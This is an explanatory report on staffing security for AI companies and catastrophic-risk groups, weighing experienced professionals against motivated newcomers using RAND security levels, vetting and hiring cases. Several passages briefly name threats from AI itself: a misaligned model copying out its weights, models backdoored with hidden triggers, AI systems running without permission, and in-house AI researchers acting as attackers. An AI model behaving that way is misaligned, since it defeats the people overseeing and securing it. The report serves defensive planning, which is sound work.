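# Recruiting security professionals or training motivated newcomers for AI and catastrophic-risk security

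## What the security jobs are and who could fill them

Information security is the work of protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from people who would read, alter or take it without permission. Companies that build advanced AI need people to do this work, and so do the smaller organisations that try to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI. Both hold information that could help someone cause a catastrophe. They can recruit experienced security staff, who may not share the concern about catastrophic risk, or train people who share the concern but lack the skill.

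In this report, a security professional is someone with years of paid security work who does not start from a concern about catastrophic risk. A motivated newcomer is someone who already wants to reduce that risk but has little or no security experience. For example, if a research organisation of thirty people advertised for its first head of security, the professional might be an engineer who has defended a bank's network for twelve years and has no interest in catastrophic risk. The newcomer might be a programmer who has cared about catastrophic risk since university but has never defended a network.

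The engineer has a security mindset, the habit of looking for ways someone could make a system fail, and has used it against real attackers. The programmer has risk context, an understanding of how advanced AI or biology could cause a catastrophe and which information would help someone cause one. Whoever gets the job will have to learn much of what the other knows.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, called Coefficient Giving since 2025, once searched for a security professional without success. Two of its staff, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, argued in 2019 that people worried about catastrophic risk should consider training for security work. Whether a professional or a motivated newcomer is the better choice depends heavily on the job, and the jobs differ a lot.

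### What needs protecting

The best-studied asset is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also strip out the developer's safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

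Research insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, are harder to protect than model weights. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while insights are in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

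Neither RAND report is about protecting dangerous biological information or confidential plans, which matter more to small organisations because few of them train large models. A biosecurity group may hold a method for making a virus spread more easily, or a list of gaps in the screening of DNA orders. A grantmaker or policy group may hold unpublished strategy, or things that officials told it in confidence. Most of this information is more like an insight than a file of model weights, because it is short, several people need it for their work, and a copy in somebody's memory can be as useful as a copy on a disk. The insights report is therefore probably the better guide to protecting it, although it was written with AI companies in mind.

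Secrecy is only part of the work. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the usual three goals: confidentiality keeps sensitive information secret, integrity keeps data authentic and uncorrupted, and availability keeps systems running when people need them. A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which assets need protection. It should also cover which goal matters most for each asset. The bank engineer could describe the attackers' methods without much help, but might well miss that a dull-looking appendix on laboratory procedure is the most dangerous document the organization holds.

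### What each security level asks of staff

For its report on model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It used the interviews and published cases to list 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. Some are common, such as exploiting unpatched software or tricking an employee into revealing a password over the phone. Others barely involve a network, such as sending in a fake janitor with a USB stick, bugging an office, bribing a researcher or seizing a data centre with soldiers. Strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for a gap elsewhere. RAND adds that even some senior security experts do not know about certain tools that well-funded states have, or assume those tools cannot work.

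RAND then ranked attackers in five classes, based mainly on their people, time, money and access, and defined a security level for defending against each class. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should keep out | Examples of measures | Security staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; encrypted weights | Possibly one person, able to handle a rudimentary breach |
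| SL2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware security keys | A qualified team, in-house or external, on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million; insiders | Two people approve each change to sensitive code; at most 20 people can copy the weights | At least two dozen people or 5% of all employees, whichever is larger; at least one with hands-on experience of state-level attacks |
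| SL4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state behind them | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; no phones near the weights | About 100 people or more; at least ten with hands-on experience of state-level attacks; many able to find unknown software flaws |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading state behind them | Weights on a fully isolated network, except in production; nobody works with them alone | As SL4, plus a dedicated team that hunts for unknown flaws |

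The staffing figures come from expert judgement, not from tests of different-sized teams against attackers, and RAND offers its benchmarks as rough calibration for security teams. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable class of attacker.

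Up to SL2, the work is mostly applying known security practices everywhere. Staff install security updates on personal devices within seven days, send fake phishing emails to find out who clicks, and hire outsiders to try to break in. RAND advises organisations at this stage to rely on established products, because home-made defences are more likely to add flaws than to remove them. The main danger is overlooking something. A conscientious newcomer with a good checklist and an experienced adviser could probably do much of this work, but they would need to learn how to handle a breach before the first real one.

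SL3 is a different job because defenders must assume that the attacker already has a way in, as an employee or through a flaw that nobody else knows about, so they redesign how researchers access the weights. For example, RAND suggests a server that lets approved staff run any code but sends back only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than 280 years. RAND wants a wide safety margin because a thief may not need all of the weights. Making such a server tolerable for researchers takes knowledge of both attackers and machine learning, which can come from different people.

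By SL4, the defenders no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. They also need authority, and RAND wants the security team to be able to veto product and workplace decisions, even commercially important ones. They need colleagues who have defended against intelligence services or worked for one. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, says that the national security community has this knowledge and cautions that many people in industry may lack it. The bank engineer's twelve years of experience could therefore be ample for SL2 but leave a large gap at SL4, so a job advertisement that asks for experience needs to specify which attackers it should cover.

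RAND gives team sizes and some of the experience a team should have, but makes no recommendation on whom to recruit. It leaves open whether employers should hire people with that experience or develop it in their staff, and whether security staff should care about catastrophic risk.

### Insiders and vetting

RAND's experts broadly agreed that people inside the organisation are a significant risk. SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND estimated a 60 to 80 percent chance that the most capable attackers in the third class could use bribery or extortion to get closer to the weights at a company with only basic security.

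Hiring is one of the 38 attack routes. A state can train someone to be a strong applicant and wait for a target organization to hire them. RAND estimated that ordinary criminals have little chance of succeeding this way, while the most capable states have a better than 80 percent chance. An applicant with an impressive security CV or a record of concern about AI risk could still be such a plant.

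Shared concern can even make someone easier to manipulate. A foreign intelligence officer can hide who is asking and fit the story to the target's beliefs. In one of RAND's examples, an employee thinks AI progress should be slower, and an adversary approaches them with a scheme that would supposedly slow it. Many motivated newcomers share that view. Their concern may also make them more careful with secrets than a colleague who sees only another corporate asset. An employer has no good way of knowing in advance which effect will be stronger, so motivation is a poor substitute for vetting.

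At SL3, RAND recommends background checks on every employee and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also recommends that staff know how to report odd behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information out, in which people had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. At SL4, RAND models its checks on those closest to the weights on the US programme that checks the reliability of people who handle nuclear weapons. It also suggests occasional integrity tests, but acknowledges that it is unclear how well they predict misconduct.

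Protecting insights intrudes further into employees' lives, because employees carry the insights in their heads. The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently put human intelligence, the use of people to obtain secrets, at the top of their concerns. The second of the report's five levels includes security training and proper exit procedures for departing employees. The fourth requires employees to report relationships, submit publications for review, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and take compulsory holidays, so that a stand-in has a chance to notice anything strange. The fifth adds government clearance or an equivalent check, bans remote work on the insights, and provides living quarters on site. Much of this is work for investigators, interviewers and trainers, so an employer that hires only engineers will have nobody to do it.

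The specialists also split by background. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence thought them essential for defending against states. An employer that hires its head of security from either background is probably also taking a side in that dispute, even if it doesn't realize it.

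*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force, sets out a vetting system that gives every position one of five sensitivity grades. It requires all staff to fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's clearance questionnaire, and the top two grades also require interviews with the applicant and referees. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest grade and every 13 months at the highest. When two people jointly authorise an operation on model weights, at least one of them must be in a position of the highest grade.

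The drafters doubt that private vetting can be good enough against the most capable states, and they leave open whether governments will have to help. If that help involved formal clearances, nationality and foreign ties could exclude many applicants before anyone considered their skill or motives.

### Four kinds of job

The head of security at a small organisation handles laptops, accounts, travel advice, staff training and suppliers, and has to challenge directors who reuse passwords. By RAND's staffing figures, the thirty-person organisation would need two dozen security staff at SL3. One person can realistically aim for SL1 or SL2, with outside cover at night, and may protect the most dangerous material best by persuading colleagues not to hold it. The job takes broad skills, tact and a sound sense of which information is dangerous. The head of security also has no senior colleague to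 catch mistakes, which makes the programmer a weaker candidate.

A specialist engineer at a frontier AI company owns one part of a large system, such as managing encryption keys, detecting intruders or isolating the servers that hold the weights. Colleagues can supply the risk context, so the bank engineer's indifference matters less here and depth of experience matters more. RAND's SL3 team needs only one member who has dealt with state-level attacks, which leaves room for newcomers to learn beside senior colleagues.

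Security researchers work on defences that do not exist yet. RAND would like a sealed device that can run a model but never release its weights, and it knew of no working example. Thiergart and colleagues say that detecting booby-trapped training data is an unsolved problem. They also count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but leave specific defences against it to later drafts. Experience running a bank's defences helps only somewhat with such problems, and skill in machine learning, cryptography or chip design may help more. Hardly anyone has long experience of attacks specific to AI, because the field is so young. A technically strong newcomer is therefore at less of a disadvantage in this job than in the other technical posts, and risk context helps in choosing which problem to work on.

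A policy adviser helps governments, funders or company boards decide how much security to require, and whether a company that claims SL3 has reached it. The adviser doesn't configure systems, but has to notice when an engineer says a measure is impossible when it is only expensive. *From Principles to Rules* suggests that regulators draw on the national security community when they write security requirements, so an adviser needs to know whom to ask and understand the answers. RAND describes two ways such rules go wrong: if they are too loose, a company can follow them all and still be insecure, and if they are too rigid, it concentrates on a checklist instead of its own weak points. An adviser who has never done security work will find it hard to tell which of these is happening, and one who doesn't understand the risks may not know which models or documents are worth the expense of protecting.

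## Deciding whether a post needs security skill or risk context more

Whichever candidate the thirty-person organisation hires, it will have to work around a gap in security skill or risk context while the new head of security learns. Which gap is easier to manage depends on how long it takes to close, how much damage a wrong threat model could do in the meantime, and whom the organisation can trust with its secrets. Published advice looks contradictory, partly because the people giving it have compared different kinds of candidate.

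### The 2019 case for motivated candidates

In *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) argued that people already focused on global catastrophic risk (GCR) might be especially useful in security posts. In both AI and biology, such people might put more effort into defending against states. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought states were the most likely source of sophisticated cyberattacks, and worried that secret state bioweapon programmes would want biological research. For example, someone studying countermeasures to pathogens might write down weaknesses in existing defences to help fix them, and an attacker could use the same notes.

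On AI, motivated staff might pay more attention to problems specific to very advanced systems, such as whether those systems do what their developers intend. They could also press a leading AI company to work harder on preventing accidents as well as theft and misuse. On biology, they might work more with academics and think tanks. Zabel and Muehlhauser also expected them to be more used to explicit forecasts and cost-effectiveness estimates, which would help them do the work and communicate with colleagues who think that way.

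However, the argument compares motivated people with other candidates "with similar levels of experience and innate talent". If two engineers had each defended a bank for twelve years, it would be a reason to choose the one who also worried about pandemics. It doesn't help an employer choose between the bank engineer and the programmer, because their experience is so different. It is about how useful motivated people would be once they had the skill, and Zabel and Muehlhauser expected the training to be very challenging. They also had no record of how such people had performed in these posts, and wrote "might" throughout.

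### Which gap takes longer to close

One commenter on the 2019 post, who had once tried to hire a security officer, doubted that training would make enough people good at security. The commenter suspected that becoming good at security by working in it is much harder than becoming good at machine learning by working in that field. Broad roles seemed even harder to prepare for, because someone who learned to secure web browsers might struggle to apply the general lessons to biosecurity. The commenter therefore thought it might be worth getting established security professionals interested in catastrophic risk, but also wanted more people to try security careers. The commenter called these claims unsubstantiated and based them on a little security work and some acquaintances in the field.

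The same commenter knew many security people who thought the usual concerns about catastrophic risk were wrong, which suggests that persuading them could be slow. But an employer doesn't have to persuade them. The bank engineer can learn which laboratory methods are dangerous, and who might want them, without believing that pandemics are the world's most important problem.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours agrees with the commenter about speed. Its June 2026 career review, *AI security*, says people can gain AI context much more easily than they can build security skill quickly, because the AI knowledge is mostly conceptual and people can teach it to themselves, whereas thinking like an attacker takes time and practice. As an example of what happens without that practice, the review says early researchers on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working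 against their users, overlooked useful ideas from sandboxing, an existing technique for running untrusted software in a sealed-off environment.

In June, 80,000 Hours recommended the career to anyone well suited to it. By October 2026, it had narrowed the recommendation to people who have security experience or can build it quickly, but its advice about AI context had not changed.

Some training fits this view. In 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised BlueDot Impact's seven-day AI security bootcamp for experienced security professionals. A week may be enough to introduce them to the main problems, but is unlikely to teach them to recognise the most dangerous paragraph in a biology paper. Still, no course that short gives a programmer the experience of handling a dozen breaches.

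Experience seems to take longer to acquire than knowledge. Ron Green told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in evidence published on openparliament.ca, that he could train someone with a technology degree on the job in his security operations centres, but that he found it hard to get people who had defended large networks.

Abbey Chaver, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, reached a similar view in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, written between November 2025 and mid-February 2026. The post covers five neglected problems: protecting models from theft and tampering, controlling who can use them, verifying what large computing centres are doing, getting useful work from AI systems that nobody fully trusts, and catching AI systems that run without permission. Chaver's list of the scarcest people begins with mid-career security engineers who have worked at frontier AI companies,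 at the largest cloud providers or in national security. It also includes engineers who know machine learning systems in depth and people who can write standards or win over policymakers.

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced work on these problems with existential risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. To reach these estimates, Chaver listed organisations and guessed how many people at each contribute. The ranges for the individual problems add up to 88 to 150 people, including only one to five working on how to detect and respond to AI systems running without permission. Chaver calls the investigation relatively shallow and says it probably missed independent and unpublished work.

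Judging by these numbers, a few dozen good hires would noticeably enlarge the field. The numbers don't show how the existing 120 people entered it, so an employer can't use them to judge which route works better. If mid-career engineers are the hardest people to find, an organisation that insists on one may wait a long time. Chaver nevertheless expresses interest in funding courses that teach security engineers about AI risk, which would give the context to people who already have the skill.

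### Whether the 2019 and 2026 views conflict

The arguments from Zabel and Muehlhauser and from 80,000 Hours are mostly compatible. Zabel and Muehlhauser compared people with equal skill and preferred the one more concerned about catastrophic risk, while 80,000 Hours compared people with different gaps and preferred the one who could be useful sooner. Each side also accepts part of the other's argument. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought security posts were most promising for people who already had a technical background and could train relatively quickly. 80,000 Hours considers a focus on catastrophic risk helpful because few security professionals work on the worst cases. Chaver wants strategy researchers at places like RAND and IAPS to have technical security backgrounds, risk context and policy skills.

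The 2019 authors and 80,000 Hours seem to disagree about how easily professionals adapt. In the comments on their post, the 2019 authors said they had trouble finding experienced experts who readily adapted standard security thinking to their unusual threat models. 80,000 Hours expects professionals to pick up AI context as they go and thinks most posts need little of it at the start.

Both could be right about the people they had in mind. Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted one person to serve several organisations with different needs, in biology as well as AI, while the 2026 review covers AI alone. The dates matter too, because a security engineer in 2019 might never have thought of an AI model as something states would steal, or as a possible attacker. In April 2026, 80,000 Hours recounts, Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model because the model could find serious flaws in widely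 used software, and many security professionals will have followed that closely. So the 2019 warning probably applies less to AI now. It may still hold for biology, where the dangerous details get less public discussion and an employer should expect a longer briefing.

### What a wrong threat model would cost

A professional who adapts badly will protect the wrong things or prepare for the wrong attackers. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* (2026), a follow-up to Chaver's shortlist, describes several threats that someone with twelve years in bank security would not think of. In one, a government forces an AI company in its own country to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and the model then spreads into military systems. In another, the attacker is an AI system doing research inside the company. Such systems are numerous and can work without rest, but they have little access to the outside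 world and their developers can alter them directly, so the usual precautions against disloyal staff need rethinking. The post also recommends weighing each protection against the risk that it will concentrate power, which a bank's security staff rarely have to consider.

Newcomers can get the threat model wrong too. The programmer may have read a lot about state espionage and spend the first year preparing for it, while an ordinary criminal gets in through an old account that nobody closed. Small organisations do have reason to worry about states. In an earlier review, from January 2023, 80,000 Hours pointed out that a state might attack a group that monitors pathogens in order to reach the governments it works with. But spies can use an old account as easily as criminals can, so it needs closing in either case.

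One of the two mistakes is easier for a colleague to catch. A biologist who has never configured a server can notice that the engineer's threat model leaves out the appendix on laboratory procedure, but can't tell whether the programmer has set up the access logs properly, and may not find out until after a breach. At an organisation full of people who understand the risks, the engineer's ignorance of them is therefore easier to correct, as long as somebody reads the threat model before the engineer spends a year's budget on it.

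This doesn't help much if the engineer makes many small decisions that nobody reviews, such as which researcher gets an exception to a rule. It also fails if the organisation has already sent the wrong document to fifty people. An employer can install a missing security update next week, but can't take back a leaked method for making a virus more transmissible. The harder a mistake would be to reverse, the more risk context the employer should require on the first day.

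### Whether shared values make someone safer to trust

Zabel and Muehlhauser were particularly cautious about hiring anyone likely to see sensitive information and learn the weaknesses of the relevant systems. They also hoped that more people focused on catastrophic risk would enter security, so that they would have trusted advisers to help judge candidates. A reader could easily conclude from this that someone who shares the organisation's values is safer to trust with its secrets.

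Concern about catastrophic risk may make people more careful with secrets, but it can also give them a reason to leak. An employee who believes the organisation is making a terrible mistake may decide that the public, or a rival, ought to know. Suppose ten employees know a secret, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that releasing it would do good. If anyone who reaches that conclusion acts on it, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most mistaken member decides for everyone. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that motivated people might be better at allowing for the curse. They may be, but they are also more likely to be tempted, since an indifferent engineer has little reason to consider whether a leak would prevent a catastrophe.

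Individual cases don't show whether security professionals or people worried about AI are less likely to leak. In *Security*, a talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker recalls an engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google. Google has one of the best reputations for security in the industry, so the case shows that working for a careful employer doesn't make someone trustworthy, but it doesn't show that a person worried about AI would have behaved better. Finding out would require comparing how often people in each group leak when they have similar access, and none of the arguments for either route uses such a comparison.

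Employers may also mistake acquaintance for shared values. The programmer may have volunteered for the organisation, where three staff members can describe how the programmer handled a confidential matter. Their accounts are useful evidence of discretion, but not of shared values. The engineer may have equally good evidence, such as a former manager who can describe years of access to customers' accounts. An employer should ask both candidates for evidence of discretion and give no extra credit for agreeing with the mission.

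It also helps to reduce what the person needs to know. The engineer can encrypt a folder, limit who opens it and log every access without reading its contents, while a biologist decides which documents belong there. This works less well for a head of security, who will inevitably learn where the organisation is weak.

### A worked comparison

This calculation uses invented numbers to show how much the waiting time matters. Suppose a newcomer needs 4 years of training to do the job well. A professional is ready after 2 years, which includes 18 months for the employer to find one and 6 months to brief them. Neither leaves, and both are equally productive once ready.

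| Option | Years before full productivity | Productive years out of 5 | Productive years out of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomer, 4 years of training | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Professional, 18-month search | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Professional, 2-year search | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Professional, 3.5-year search | 4 | 1 | 11 |

With the original inputs, the professional always has two more productive years than the newcomer. That amounts to three times as much productive work over 5 years, but only 18 percent more over 15 years. Over H years, the newcomer contributes more only if each of their productive years is worth more than (H − 2)/(H − 4) of the professional's. The 2019 argument gives reasons why a motivated person's years might be worth somewhat more. It is easy to believe they are worth 18 percent more than an equally skilled colleague's, but hard to believe they are worth three times as much,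 except perhaps where a wrong threat model would be disastrous and nobody else could correct it.

The last two rows change only the length of the search. Green told the committee that some of his posts had taken two years to fill, so an 18-month search is plausible. Even after a two-year search, the professional is still well ahead over 5 years. The two options tie only when the search takes three and a half years, after which training the newcomer would have been quicker. An employer can't know in advance how long a search will take, but one that has searched for two years without finding a plausible candidate should stop assuming that the next month will produce one.

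Some of the assumptions are unfair to the newcomer, who would contribute something during the four years of training. *We need non-cybersecurity people too* (2024), by a security specialist, argues that capable technologists from other fields make an enormous difference to security because they build systems that are reliable and possible to secure. If so, the programmer could do useful work from the first week. Other assumptions are unfair to the professional, because four years of training would not give the programmer the judgement that the engineer has built up in twelve, and few people stay in one job for 15 years.

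The 5-year column deserves more weight for AI posts, since 80,000 Hours calls the area unusually time-sensitive and defences that arrive in the 2030s may be too late. A biosecurity organisation that expects to hold dangerous information for decades can reasonably give more weight to the longer period.

### Applying this to two jobs

For the head of security at the thirty-person organisation, security skill takes longer to learn than risk context, and nobody else there can supply it. A wrong threat model would be harmful because the head of security writes it, but most of the other staff have risk context and can correct it. Both candidates need the same trust checks. This favours the engineer, provided one named colleague who understands the risks well reviews the threat model and joins decisions about the most dangerous documents. If the organisation can't find an engineer, or only needs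 protection against amateurs, the programmer is a sensible choice, with an experienced adviser to call when something goes wrong.

The answer is less clear for a security researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI systems. Experience matters more than the youth of the field suggests. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* asks for people who have designed security for complicated software projects, attacked systems for a living or used mathematics to prove that software behaves as specified. Teams without any such people have neglected sandboxing. But a researcher who misjudges the threat model could spend years on the wrong problem, and an outsider to AI is more likely to make that mistake. The researcher may also need access to few secrets, particularly if the work is for publication, and other researchers can find errors before anyone relies on the results. A technically strong newcomer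 is therefore a reasonable hire if the team already has an experienced security professional. Otherwise, the team should probably hire the professional first.

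## Recruiting experienced security professionals

An organisation that decides to hire the bank engineer still has to find one, make an acceptable offer and use their experience well. Open Philanthropy's search is the best-documented attempt by a funder or small organisation in this field, and it had problems at almost every stage.

### Open Philanthropy's search

Open Philanthropy started looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018, mainly to help the organisations it funded. The expert would work out which security measures were feasible and how well they would deter attackers, help grantees adopt them, and build a field of security experts concerned with catastrophic risk. When Zabel and Muehlhauser described the search in mid-2019, Open Philanthropy had still not found anyone.

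Senior professionals and candidates had consistently told Open Philanthropy that it was a seller's market. Good people could often choose jobs managing large teams on interesting projects, for six- or seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy's post would bring less prestige in the field, and its lack of a standard job title could put off anyone cautious about their career. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to attract or judge candidates easily, and it was cautious about giving anyone access to its secrets. As a funder, it also worried that grantees might feel obliged to work with its hire despite misgivings.

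Zabel and Muehlhauser gave no figures for how many people applied, what salary they offered or where candidates dropped out, so it is hard to tell which reason mattered most. The reason matters because an employer that gets no applicants should advertise elsewhere, while one whose good candidates decline should change its offer.

One commenter had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no harder than other hiring. They thought an employer could probably find someone to protect even an unusual set-up on Amazon's cloud, perhaps for more than $200 an hour. The reply was that Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, who had not met its needs. It wanted someone closer to a security officer, who would think through new threat models that might include targeted attacks by states, design partly custom systems to address them, and train the people using those systems. The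 officer could outsource the cloud work. It may typically be fairly easy to buy a defined piece of security work but much harder to hire someone who can decide what work is needed.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have announced that it filled the post. In autumn 2023, its biosecurity team advertised for a "Security Associate/Lead" in Washington, one of the jobs in the hiring round that staff discussed in *AMA* (2023). This job was narrower and involved providing secure IT for the team, fixing its security problems and responding to incidents. Open Philanthropy put sharing the mission first in its list of desirable qualities and said that experience in security roles was welcome but "not required". It was therefore willing to consider a motivated newcomer for at least one security post, perhaps because of what it had learned from the first search or because it thought a smaller job needed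 less experience.

### Defining the post

The 2018 post combined the work of an adviser, an engineer and a field-builder, for several organisations in both AI and biology. Few people have done all of that, so most applicants would have had an obvious gap in their experience. An employer with a role this broad will probably reject each candidate for a different reason, or have interviewers who disagree about what the job is.

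The job description should specify who the attackers are, whose systems the person will protect and which decisions that person can make alone. The thirty-person organisation might ask for someone to bring its own systems up to SL2 within a year. It could call the post "head of security", a title later employers will recognise.

The employer can then remove from the role any work it could contract out. Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote 80,000 Hours' 2023 career review, thinks contractors can work well on tasks that need a lot of expertise but little judgement about the mission, such as installing a security product. A commenter on the review proposed a specialist consultancy that would advise organisations on managing contractors and help contractors understand the organisations. The field would then need relatively few people who knew both security and catastrophic risk.

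Another commenter, who had worked in information security for more than six years, liked the idea but wanted to try it on one or two organisations first. They also thought it healthy for each organisation to have one person, such as a head of security, who was personally responsible for security going well and had the power to make decisions and enough knowledge to check other people's advice. Consultancies often don't carry that responsibility, though a trusted one could help organisations choose their heads of security.

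A consultancy of roughly this kind now exists. According to Impactpool's *Wavefront Security* profile, Wavefront was founded in 2023 and provides at-cost services, such as login policies and rules for document access, to nonprofits including AI evaluators and biosecurity groups. Open Philanthropy recommended a $206,464 grant to subsidise its work, and Longterm Wiki's *Wavefront Security* page dates the grant to September 2024. That is about 17 months' pay at the top of the range for the 2023 security post, and it could help several organisations. But Wavefront's staff can't easily decide whether a biosecurity group should keep a dangerous document. A consultancy could handle the basics for the thirty-person organisation during the search, provided one director takes responsibility for the decisions.

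### Reaching candidates

Most security professionals don't read job boards for people worried about catastrophic risk. An employer that advertises only there will get many enthusiastic applicants but few who have defended a large network.

The application form can put candidates off too. One reader of the 2019 post complained that interested security experts needed a Google account even to see the form, and expected many privacy-minded people to give up. An employer is unlikely to notice the problem, because people put off by the form never make contact. Asking a security professional to try the form first would be an easy precaution.

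Some groups now go where security professionals already meet. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish describes drawing about 100 people at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. He also mentions that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, ran a reading group that trained security engineers. AI Security Forum's *Speakers* page for 2025 events in Las Vegas and Tel Aviv lists the security chief of Oracle's cloud business and the founders of several security firms, alongside staff from RAND and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI systems.

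Heron AI Security, an initiative to protect frontier AI models and the computers they run on, includes experienced security professionals. Its head of cyber has long analysed malicious software, and one co-founder served in Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence. Professionals may take the subject more seriously when they hear about it from people with similar careers. But it is hard to tell from a list of speakers whether anyone in the audience changed jobs. An employer can find out more easily by asking every experienced applicant how they heard about the post.

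### Making an offer they would accept

Open Philanthropy's 2023 position paid about $114,000 to $146,000, including a retirement contribution. In 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, advertised on Effective Altruism's Opportunities Board for an AI security researcher in San Francisco at $214,000 to $280,000. OpenAI has offered $293,000 to $405,000 for someone to lead security preparedness for its AI coding agents. The bottom of OpenAI's range is twice the top of Open Philanthropy's. Differences in date, city and seniority explain some of that gap, but a small employer that bases its pay on the 2023 figures will probably lose experienced candidates when it tells them the salary.

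It is harder to say whether the seller's market has lasted. The 2019 claim came partly from candidates, who had an interest in making themselves sound scarce. More recently, The Stack reported that Anthropic was hiring widely across security. Anthropic first posted *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026), an advert for a senior post, in February and was still updating it in late August. That might mean suitable people are hard to find, or that Anthropic uses one advert to hire several engineers.

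Even if hiring has become easier overall, frontier AI companies are now serious competitors for the people small organisations most want. In 2018, a security engineer who cared about AI risk might have accepted lower pay because few well-paid security jobs dealt with it. That engineer can now work on the same problem at Anthropic or OpenAI for far more money, so a small organisation can't rely on its mission to make up for lower pay.

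A small employer may offer things that a large company can't, such as control of the whole security programme or a four-day week. It could also hire a senior professional for one day a week and a less experienced person full time, which would cost less than a full-time senior post and might suit someone who doesn't want to leave a bank. If candidates still reach the last round and decline, the employer should ask them why before it advertises again, because pay, prestige and the oddness of the job need different remedies.

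### Testing whether they can adopt the threat model

Bloomfield gives two examples of capable people who misunderstood the purpose of their work. In the first, a company with altruistic goals hired contractors because it feared that a breach would stop it from achieving its mission. Although the work was not meant to help sales, the contractors wrote the kind of security policies that reassure business customers. They told staff to follow the policies for the good of the company, with lines such as "don't be the reason [company] loses a sale."

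In the second, Bloomfield talked to the security chief of a large technology company about AI start-ups and the harm that could follow if someone stole their technology. The security chief suggested cyber insurance, which would protect the start-ups financially. Bloomfield objected that insurance wouldn't stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens. The security chief first replied that nobody could sue the start-up over that, but then agreed. Bloomfield thought the security chief was unused to considering risks beyond a company's success and survival, rather than callous.

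Two anecdotes can't show how common this is, and Bloomfield acknowledges that other contractors might do better. But the anecdotes suggest a useful test. The thirty-person organisation could give each candidate a two-page description of an invented biosecurity group and ask what needs protecting. An interviewer could then explain that the worst outcome would be an irreversible leak that harmed people outside the group, and ask for a revised answer. The revised answer matters more than the first, because a bank engineer has had no reason to think this way before. But a head of security works mostly without prompting, so a week later the organisation should set a similar exercise about a different kind of secret, with no explanation, to see whether the candidate still applies the lesson.

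Interviewers should also find out whether a candidate gives stock answers. Two people discussing Bloomfield's review disagreed about air gaps, which cut a network off from the outside world. One said that staff who need to move data end up using infected USB sticks, and that AI research needs far too much outside data for an air gap to be practical. The other had used a working air gap in the Israeli military, where the computers blocked USB sticks and staff transferred files through an approved procedure. A candidate could reasonably take either side, but a good answer would address how researchers will get files in and out. A candidate who just recommends whatever the bank did is likely to struggle with an unusual threat model.

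An employer with no security staff should pay an outside professional to grade the technical half of these answers, and have a colleague who understands the risks grade the rest. If the two graders disagree about a candidate, the candidate probably has a gap in one area that the organisation would need to work around.

### Briefing them

A commenter on Bloomfield's review asked why organisations couldn't simply point out the issues they cared about most and explain how their needs differed from the norm. Bloomfield answered that the company in the first case had explained its motivation and culture clearly. The contractors still had trouble understanding, perhaps because few organisations care more about their mission than about money and many others pretend to. Security is also hard to measure and takes a lot of judgement, so contractors can easily apply their usual package.

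The answer is convincing for contractors, who often have several clients and limited time. But a permanent employee hears the mission discussed every week and sees how it shapes decisions. Bloomfield's cases are therefore weaker evidence against hiring a professional as head of security than against hiring an outside firm.

Another problem with the objection is that explaining a mission is different from explaining what it means for security. An engineer who is told only "We want to prevent pandemics" has to guess what to protect. It would be more useful to tell the engineer that the organisation would rather lose its largest grant than let the appendix on laboratory procedure leak, and to go through three or four past decisions about who could read the appendix.

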